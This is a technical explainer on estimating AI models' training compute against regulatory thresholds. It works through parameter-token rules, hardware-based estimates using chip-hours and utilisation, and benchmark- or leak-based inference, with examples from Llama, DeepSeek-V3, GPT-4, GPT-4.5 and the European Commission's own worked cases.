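Many image models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so their compute can't be calculated from their size alone. The first layer of a small image network that Epoch AI tested has 4,704 parameters. The layer applies them at 12,544 positions on a picture 224 pixels square, which takes about 118 million operations in the forward pass alone, compared with about 9,400 if we counted two operations per parameter. The Commission estimated the compute for its image-generating example from chip time instead.

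Models that handle both text and images usually convert images into tokens first. The rule then works for the main part of the model, as long as the published token count includes the image tokens. The part that converts the images needs a separate calculation. For video, the number of tokens also depends on how many frames the developer used and how finely it divided each one, so the hours of video alone aren't enough to calculate the token count.

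Developers sometimes add image abilities to a finished language model while keeping some of its parameters fixed, or frozen. According to Erben and colleagues, a frozen parameter requires four operations per token instead of six, because the software doesn't need to work out how to adjust it. This also matters to downstream modifiers, because a popular and inexpensive way to fine-tune a model is to freeze almost all of it and train a small addition. A firm that does this with an 8-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens uses about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP, whereas the usual rule would give 4.8 × 10^19.

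### Reinforcement learning

The two steps of reinforcement learning, generating answers and training on them, take different amounts of compute. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter because it needs only a forward pass, while training on it takes the full six. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, the total is eight operations per parameter for each token.

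Developers often have the model write several answers to each problem, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, and some training methods discard many of these answers. If only a quarter of the written tokens are used for training, each token used takes 14 operations per parameter: eight to write it and three discarded tokens, and six to train on it. A token count for reinforcement learning is therefore of little use unless the developer specifies whether it covers all the tokens written or only those used for training. Whether the operations used to write the answers count toward the legal total is a separate question.

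Training may also use other models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives separate formulas for generation, forward passes and backward passes, and for two helper models, one that scores the answers and one that predicts the scores. Outsiders rarely know the sizes of all these models.

The uncertainty matters little when the stage uses little compute. Erben and colleagues calculated the compute for a related method, preference tuning, in Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1-405B. The tuning processed 150 million tokens and took eight operations per parameter for each token, six for training and two for a frozen reference copy. The total was about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the compute for the original model. But if the later stages account for a fifth of the total, as one estimate suggests for DeepSeek's R1, a mistake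 in counting them can noticeably change the result.

### Counting layer by layer

When the rule doesn't fit, an estimator can add up the operations in each layer. This takes more care, and a mistake in the details can outweigh the gain in precision. Epoch AI's guide applies the method to the original Transformer, the 2017 Google design on which most current language models are based, and arrives at 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP.

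That model represents each token with 1,024 numbers. Its attention layers have 16 parallel parts called heads, each of which takes in all 1,024 numbers and produces 64. Epoch AI's calculation uses 64 as the width of both the input and the output. Changing only the input width to 1,024 gives the following.

| Step | Input width 64 (as published) | Input width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer, per token | 2.6 × 10^6 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^6 FLOP |
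| Whole forward pass, per token | 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^8 FLOP |
| Full training run | 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP |

The correction raises the total by 34%. The simple rule supports the higher figure. It gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP for 7.5 billion tokens and the 213 million parameters that the Transformer's developers reported, which is within 3% of the corrected count.

Epoch AI checked its description of the model by counting the parameters and got 210 million, almost exactly the reported number. But the count repeats the same error, which makes it too low. It also includes three separate vocabulary tables, while the 2017 model uses a single table for all three purposes. This second error hides the first because it raises the count by a similar amount.

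The Commission expects providers' estimates to be accurate to within 30%, and this error alone would put an estimate outside that range, although no legal decision depends on a model this small. A firm that relies on a detailed count should also apply the simple rule, and look for a reason if the two results differ by more than the context length can explain.

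## Working back from chips, time and utilisation

A developer may publish how long it ran its chips without saying how many tokens it trained on. An outsider can then estimate training compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (in the previous formula it was the number of parameters), L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved on average. Developers often publish the product of N and L, as chip-hours or chip-days. If the number of chips changed during the run, the European Commission suggests applying the formula to each period and adding the results.

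Epoch AI illustrates the method with iGPT-L, a version of the image model ImageGPT that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI published only the type of chip and the number of chip-days. Epoch AI assumed that the chips used 16-bit numbers, for which their peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and that they achieved 30% of that peak. At 50%, the compute estimate would be 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

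### Why utilisation is usually a guess

Chips can't run at their peak speed throughout a training run because they have to wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations can't start until others have finished. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% for language models. When developers don't report utilisation, as is often the case, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models of a similar period.

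Utilisation varies even more across small runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an earlier guide to both methods, reports rates between 30% and 75% in tests of image networks on single chips.

The assumed utilisation can determine which side of a legal threshold a model falls on. The Commission's example Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, which gives 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above its indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. At 30% utilisation, the result is 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold. The Commission doesn't explain why it chose 50%, which is at the top of Epoch AI's typical range.

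A firm calculating its own compute should also check how its monitoring software measures "GPU utilisation". The figure is often the share of time in which a chip was doing any work at all, which can be close to 100% even when the chip is running at a third of its peak speed.

### Recomputed operations

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, known as activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them during the backward pass. The chips perform these extra operations, but the Commission lets providers leave them out of training compute.

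Engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that training requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation also counts operations that are repeated during the run, so it gives a higher percentage for the same run.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), a paper on widely used training software, includes repeated work in its compute count. A training step normally takes as much compute as three forward passes, but the paper's formula uses four because the software runs the forward pass again. A utilisation of 52% calculated this way is 39% without the repeated pass. A firm that used the 52% figure to estimate compute from chips and time would get a result a third higher than the compute the Commission counts.

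The difference is smaller when the software repeats only part of the work. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which describes faster attention software for models of biological cells, counts the backward pass as 2.5 forward passes, including 0.5 for recomputation. That raises the total for attention from 3 forward passes to 3.5, or by 17%.

### Number formats

Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with, from 32 bits to 16 or from 16 to 8, typically doubles its peak speed. Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so the number format affects the total only through the peak speed. Assuming the wrong format can double or halve the estimate.

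Sometimes the range is wider. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that these unknowns could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

If a developer doesn't state the number format, the model's date and the developer's resources help identify it. Epoch AI's earlier guide suggests assuming 32-bit numbers for models from before 2019 and 16-bit numbers for large company models after that. Epoch AI now uses a language model to help sort models by format, and found an error rate of 4% in a test on 192 models.

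Some chip makers' data sheets also list a higher speed that assumes sparsity, meaning that a fixed share of the parameters are zero and the chip can skip them. In Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, only an asterisk marks these speeds. They don't apply to ordinary training, and using them typically doubles the estimate.

### Llama 3.1-405B

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model to test the hardware method against a reported total. Meta's model card on Microsoft's Azure lists 30.84 million H100 hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and gives the measured utilisation for each of three set-ups as a percentage of the 16-bit peak.

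| Set-up | Utilisation | Hardware estimate | Compared with Meta's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 chips, passages of 8,192 tokens | 43% | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 24% higher |
| 16,384 chips, passages of 8,192 tokens | 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 18% higher |
| 16,384 chips, passages of 131,072 tokens | 38% | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10% higher |

Each row applies one utilisation rate to all the chip-hours. The true average lies between these rates, since Meta used different set-ups at different stages.

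Recomputation doesn't explain the gap, because Meta avoided it for the shorter passages, which made up most of the training. Meta's total matches what the simple rule gives for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, and that rule leaves out attention, which explains part of the gap. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for this model per passage of 8,192 tokens, or 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the whole dataset. The middle row is only 9% above that.

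The chip-hours may also cover more than training on the 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta describes them as the total time required for training, which could include later stages and time lost to faults. Faults probably added little. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures, which occurred about every three hours, lowered utilisation by about 1%.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 shows how using the wrong number format affects a compute estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. Counting six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

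*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the hardware, gives a utilisation of 38.9% calculated from the 16-bit peak speed, so the percentage is only correct with that peak. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, though it kept attention and some other parts at higher precision. An outsider who follows the usual advice, to look up the peak speed for the format used in training, would therefore choose the 8-bit peak by mistake.

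| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 trillion | 38.9%, as published | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit, 1,979 trillion | 38.9%, wrongly paired | 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit, 1,979 trillion | 19.5%, converted | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The paper also gives the achieved speed, 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip. A firm that finds such a figure should use it in place of H × U, because the firm then doesn't have to choose a peak speed.

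When several formats share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, because it errs on the high side. A high estimate is cautious for a developer checking whether it has crossed 10^25 FLOP, but incautious for a downstream modifier, because it raises the modifier's own limit.

DeepSeek's inputs are also consistent. The hardware paper reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. This is almost exactly the published number, so the published hours include hardly any idle time or other work. The remaining 12% gap between the correct hardware estimate and the simple rule probably comes from operations the rule leaves out, such as attention and a small extra module trained to predict tokens further ahead.

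The hours and the tokens have to cover the same training. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million hours includes training on longer passages and the later stages, but its count of 14.8 trillion tokens does not. Using that total would add about 5% to the estimate.

### The 2017 Transformer

A figure in a developer's own paper can be a rough hardware estimate too. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, gives 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the larger of its two main models. Google's researchers got this by multiplying eight P100 chips by 3.5 days and 9.5 trillion FLOP per second. They describe that speed as an estimate of what the chip could sustain, but it is close to the P100's theoretical peak for 32-bit numbers, so in effect they assumed nearly 100% utilisation.

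Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a third of Google's figure. Correcting the input width, as described earlier, raises the count to 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP, but Google's figure is still 2.5 times as high.

The other inputs are sound. The paper reports 300,000 training steps of one second each, which is 3.5 days. Each step processed about 25,000 source-language tokens through one half of the model and about 25,000 target-language tokens through the other, so Epoch AI was right to count 25,000 passes through the whole model. Utilisation is therefore the likely cause of the discrepancy. For the two methods to agree, the chips must have averaged about 40% of the speed Google assumed, which is a normal rate.

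### The Commission's Model H

The largest disagreement involves one of the Commission's own examples. Model H is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 370,000 hours on the 80-gigabyte H100, and the Commission again assumed 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives the result as 6.5 × 10^23, the highest total among its eight examples, though Model H is one of the smallest models.

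Model H is probably Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists 1.23 billion parameters and 370,000 hours on the same type of chip. The Commission hasn't confirmed the match, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

The card also gives a token count of up to 9 trillion, which allows a count of operations:

6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This result is a tenth of the Commission's figure. The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, 10^23, lies between the two results. If Meta used fewer than 9 trillion tokens for this model, the gap is wider.

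For the count to be right, the chips must have averaged only 5% of their peak speed. Meta's other small models show a similar pattern, although 5% looks implausible for a company that achieved around 40% on its largest model. The table gives the utilisation that would make the two methods agree, based on Meta's published chip-hours and token counts.

| Model | Hours on the H100 | Tokens | Counted operations | Implied utilisation |
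|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 30.84 million | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 35% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.0 million | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.46 million | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 14% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 460,000 | up to 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 11% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 370,000 | up to 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 5% |

The implied utilisation falls as the models get smaller. Either Meta used its chips much less efficiently for small models, or the hours include work that the token counts don't cover. Meta hasn't published enough to determine which is true, but some explanations for the 1B model fit the evidence better than others.

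Meta made the model by pruning, which means cutting parameters out of a larger model, and then by distillation, which means training it to imitate the predictions of larger models, in this case Llama 3.1-8B and 70B. The 370,000 hours apparently exclude the large amount of compute needed to run those two models, which would otherwise be an obvious explanation. The card lists 86,000 hours separately for generating the predictions, and its overall total of 916,000 hours is roughly the sum of those hours and the training hours it lists.

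Pruning doesn't explain much either if Meta pruned the model before most of the training. At 35% utilisation, the model would have needed to average about 8.5 billion parameters over all 9 trillion tokens to account for the hours.

Attention accounts for some of the gap. *ForgeTrain* (2026) puts it at 18.8% of the operations for a model with 500 million parameters and passages of 4,096 tokens. For that model, the true total is about 1.2 times a count that omits attention, far less than ten times. Attention would matter far more if Meta had trained mainly on very long passages. The card doesn't give the length of the training passages, but Meta used very long ones for only a small part of Llama 3.1-405B's training.

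The 3B model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B model but took only 24% more hours. If both processed the same number of tokens, most of the time went on something that hardly depends on model size. The extra hours for the extra parameters imply a utilisation of about 33%, which is normal. So the chips may have spent much of the time waiting, perhaps for the larger models' stored predictions, or the hours may include other work that took about as long for both models. Two models are too few to be sure.

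On this evidence, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. The Commission's threshold doesn't depend on Model H, since the other seven examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. But a firm that modifies Llama 3.2 1B and takes the Commission's figure as the original's compute would set its own limit about ten times too high.

### When the two methods check each other

Erben and colleagues cite research finding that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. The gap is larger for Model H and Llama 3.1-8B, so a factor of two isn't a safe limit. At a standard 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the 8B model, nearly three times the result of the counting method.

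Agreement between the two estimates can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Engineers calculate MFU by multiplying the operations per token by the tokens processed per second and dividing by the peak speed, so an estimate based on a published MFU already contains a count of operations. If it agrees with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that confirms that the hours and the tokens are consistent, but it is weak evidence that the count per token is right. The agreement is not evidence of either if somebody chose the utilisation to make the results match.

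If utilisation is assumed, the check can only catch large errors, because the typical range of 30 to 50% already allows the result to vary by a factor of 1.7. For example, a firm that mistakenly used all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips would have needed to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak to reach that count.

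The most useful way to combine the methods is to divide the counted operations by the chip-seconds multiplied by each chip's peak speed. A result of 20 to 60% means the parameters, tokens and hours are at least compatible. If it is above 100%, one of the inputs must be wrong. A very low result suggests idle chips or hours spent on other work, so the firm should find out what the hours cover before using them.

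When the results conflict, outsiders and regulators have reason to prefer different methods. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design. Developers can also look up their own utilisation, which outsiders usually can't do. For a firm modifying an open-weight model, the count is the better choice if the developer has published the active parameters and the number of tokens. If the firm has only chip-hours, it should calculate the total at both 20% and 60% utilisation and base its own limit on the lower result, though utilisation for Meta's small models was below 20%.

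## Estimating models whose makers disclose nothing

For many closed models, outsiders know neither the number of parameters nor the chip-hours. They have to infer training compute from indirect evidence, such as test scores, leaks, data centres and remarks by the developer's staff. Epoch AI has used all of these, and two of its estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of six.

### Reading compute off test scores

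Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models with more training compute usually score higher, and Epoch AI's benchmark method uses this relationship to estimate a model's training compute from its scores.

Staff first collect models for which they know both the training compute and the scores, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4. For each benchmark, Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. The curve is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top score. The simplest curve of this kind is

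s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here s is the score as a share of full marks, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model gets half marks, and k is the steepness. Solving for x gives the compute that corresponds to a score:

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

On an invented benchmark with m = 24.5 and k = 2, a score of 70% corresponds to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and a score of 72% to 9.4 × 10^24, which is 12% more. Two points matter much more near the top of the scale, where 95% corresponds to 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 97% to 1.7 × 10^26, which is 84% more. Once the leading models have nearly solved a benchmark, a few lucky answers can change the estimate a lot.

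Epoch AI repeats this for every benchmark the model has a score on and takes the median. If it knows something about the developer's hardware, it combines that information with the median.

To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For the last three rows of the table, Epoch AI removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

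| Model held out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate divided by known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
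| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Two of the seven estimates, for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, are above 10^25 FLOP when the real figures are below it. Five of the seven are too high, which is the more dangerous error for a downstream modifier. The test may also overstate the method's accuracy, since it can only include models whose developers disclosed enough to calculate the real figure. Closed models could differ from these in ways outsiders cannot check.

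### The list of models above 10^25 FLOP

When Epoch AI compiled its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it first used benchmarks to find candidates, looking for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It then used the curves relating benchmark scores to training compute to estimate compute for language models whose developers had disclosed too little. Seven of the figures come mainly from scores, including those for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Those for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 combine scores with other evidence.

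The list has 33 models and ends at about mid-2025, so GPT-5 and Grok 4 are missing, although Epoch AI's own database has figures well above 10^25 FLOP for both. A firm therefore can't conclude from a newer model's absence that the model is below the threshold.

The list puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but a copy of the database from about May 2026 has no figure for it. An Epoch AI analysis using data from January 2025 gives the likely reason. Staff had used benchmarks to estimate the training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the estimates out of the main dataset because they were more speculative than most. The database has since added a figure of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the list has 3.6 × 10^25.

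Epoch AI needed another approach for video models because they have no standard benchmarks. It compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. If a video model came out within a year of Movie Gen and produced worse results, Epoch AI assumed the model had used less compute. Users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both companies had plenty of hardware, so Epoch AI put both models on the list without a compute figure.

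That is weak evidence for deciding whether a model meets a legal threshold. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for the training compute of Sora Turbo, a later version of Sora. The threshold is in the middle of that range.

### When equal scores don't mean equal compute

The benchmark method assumes that models with equal scores used about the same compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes it possible to test this. The table pairs models with similar scores and release dates, using figures from Epoch AI.

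| Models | Index scores | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) and Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 129.1 and 129.4 | 3.8 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 137.7 and 137.2 | 3.8 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^24 | 115 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) and Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 147.4 and 145.8 | 5.0 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^24 | 104 |

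These are extreme pairs, and the figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are themselves estimates. But even if both were five times too high, the ratios would still be above 20. A curve that gives one compute value for each score can't be right for both models in such a pair.

Comparing models from different years adds a more predictable error, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Suppose efficiency improves threefold each year. If a 2024 model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2025 model could reach the same scores with 10^25. A curve fitted to 2024 models would give 3 × 10^25 for the 2025 model, three times the true figure. For a 2026 model with the same scores, the estimate would be nine times the true figure.

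Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It decided this wasn't enough for Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model came out later than the others Epoch AI had estimated this way, so a compute estimate based on its scores would probably have been too high.

The benchmark method can also underestimate compute. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on its benchmark scores, but the database copy has a later figure of 3.8 × 10^26. If the later figure is right, GPT-4.5 was much less efficient than the models used to fit the curve, and the method underestimated its compute by a factor of about six.

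Distillation further weakens the link between a model's scores and its training compute. A small model that learns from a larger model's answers gains ability that came from the larger model's training. DeepSeek used distillation in the later training of V3, which included material from one of the company's R1 reasoning models, so an estimate based on V3's scores partly reflects computation that went into another model.

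Heavy reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the new training methods for reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, one model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further gets similar results. Someone who assumed from the similar scores that both models had the same amount of training would overestimate the second model's training by about nine times. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

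Benchmark scores also stop being a reliable guide to training compute when a model uses extra computation to answer. GPT-5, for example, can run at settings from minimal to high reasoning effort, and more effort usually raises its scores without any change in training. Epoch AI therefore didn't use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* instead predicts scores from compute. It fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models, assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as predicted or better. The test would have been circular if the compute figure had come from GPT-4.5's scores. Epoch AI recommends leaving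 benchmark-based estimates out of such studies, and users can filter them out with the database column for the estimation method.

### GPT-4 and the leak

OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute. The usual figure, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, depends on second-hand reports about the hardware. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of leaked details, puts the run at about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, with a utilisation of 32 to 36%. It blames the low utilisation partly on failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. The middle of those ranges gives:

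25,000 × 95 × 86,400 seconds × (312 × 10^12) × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The low and high ends give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The same leak includes about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which come to 2.2 × 10^25 operations at six per parameter per token.

The two results agree, but the leaked numbers all come from one source, and whoever compiled them may have calculated some from the others. The range of 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 covers only the uncertainty in the arithmetic, not the chance that the leak is false. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, though the database copy labels the same figure "Likely".

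Any error in GPT-4's figure carries over to estimates for other models. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10^25, the reported figure for Inflection-2, because the newer model did better on several benchmarks. That moved the model from below the 10^25 threshold to exactly on it. But a better model doesn't necessarily need more compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 later showed, so the lower figure seems at least as plausible.

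Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measures data centres against GPT-4's estimated compute and training time. A rough estimate is good enough for that comparison, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether a particular model falls above or below a legal threshold.

### GPT-4.5 and its data centre

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the number of operations. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on an outside estimate and satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It thought training probably ran from May to September 2024, and used a range of 90 to 165 days. These are 10th and 90th percentiles, so Epoch AI allowed a one-in-ten chance of a value beyond each end.

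Epoch AI used the ranges for cluster size and run length to estimate cost, but they can also be used to estimate compute. At 40% utilisation and the 16-bit peak speed, the smallest cluster and shortest run give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while the largest and longest give 5.6 × 10^26. At 30% utilisation, the low end would be 9.2 × 10^25, still above the 6.4 × 10^25 on Epoch AI's list.

Remarks by OpenAI staff point to a similar scale. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, on needing several clusters while "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's training compute, the total was about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. He may have meant something looser, such as the combined effect of more compute and better methods.

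Lockwood also infers size from price. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. A model with more active parameters costs more to run, so the prices suggest that GPT-4.5 had perhaps 10 to 15 times as many as GPT-4o. If OpenAI trained both models on the same number of tokens, Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o would put GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

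| Evidence for GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Test scores, apparently, on the list from mid-2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Cluster and duration at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Price compared with GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's database, about May 2026 | 3.8 × 10^26 |

The price estimate is the weakest because OpenAI could have set a higher profit margin on one model or trained the two on very different amounts of text. The GPT-4o figure is also an estimate, based on test scores. Epoch AI's spending analysis used 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, which would widen the price-based range to between 10^26 and 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

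A model's speed is also an imperfect guide to its size. Chips have to read the active parameters from memory to write each token, so a fast model is often a small one, but the developer can also make a large model faster by spreading it over more chips. Even with an accurate parameter count, the number of training tokens would still be unknown.

The cluster evidence seems the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the model's abilities or price. Its highest estimate is still nearly five times its lowest, before accounting for uncertainty about utilisation.

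### Remarks about cost

Executives sometimes reveal what a model cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI turned this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The calculation divides the cost by the price of a chip-hour and then applies the hardware method. Renting H100s at $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours:

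15,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

"A few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $60 million, though, and Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is $1.50 to $3. These ranges give 9.5 × 10^24 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation. The speaker's figure may also include failed runs and experiments, which would make the final run smaller.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on a reported cost and the prices of the cloud company Scaleway. If the price had been 10% higher, the estimate would have fallen to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

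### Hardware as an upper limit

A developer can't use more compute than its chips provide, so an estimate of its chip stock gives an upper limit on the compute used in its training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimated computing capacity of five leading developers, with a range for each.

The upper limit is usually far above the real figure, because developers also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Its highest estimate for GPT-4.5, which assumes the largest cluster, longest run and highest price, is $1.2 billion.

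A downstream modifier has little use for an upper limit, because it needs to know that the original model used at least a certain amount of compute. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP also gives only an upper limit. It helps to rule out a very large run, but a model that used 10^24 FLOP would also fit.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, using 246 million H100-hours. It based the H100-hours figure on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the result is very uncertain.

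The hours and the operations are hard to reconcile. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 246 million hours would produce 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so Epoch AI's total implies a utilisation of 57%, above the typical range of 30 to 50%. If xAI did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, the same total would imply about 29%, which is reasonable.

Reinforcement learning makes a lower figure more likely, because chips spend much of their time generating answers, which they do less efficiently. If half of Grok 4's hours went to pre-training at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. The split and both rates are invented, but they show how much a total can depend on details xAI hasn't published.

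GPT-5 shows the risk of extrapolating from earlier models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT generation had been about a hundred times as large as the last, which would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. The figure in Epoch AI's database is 6.6 × 10^25, about a fifteenth of that.

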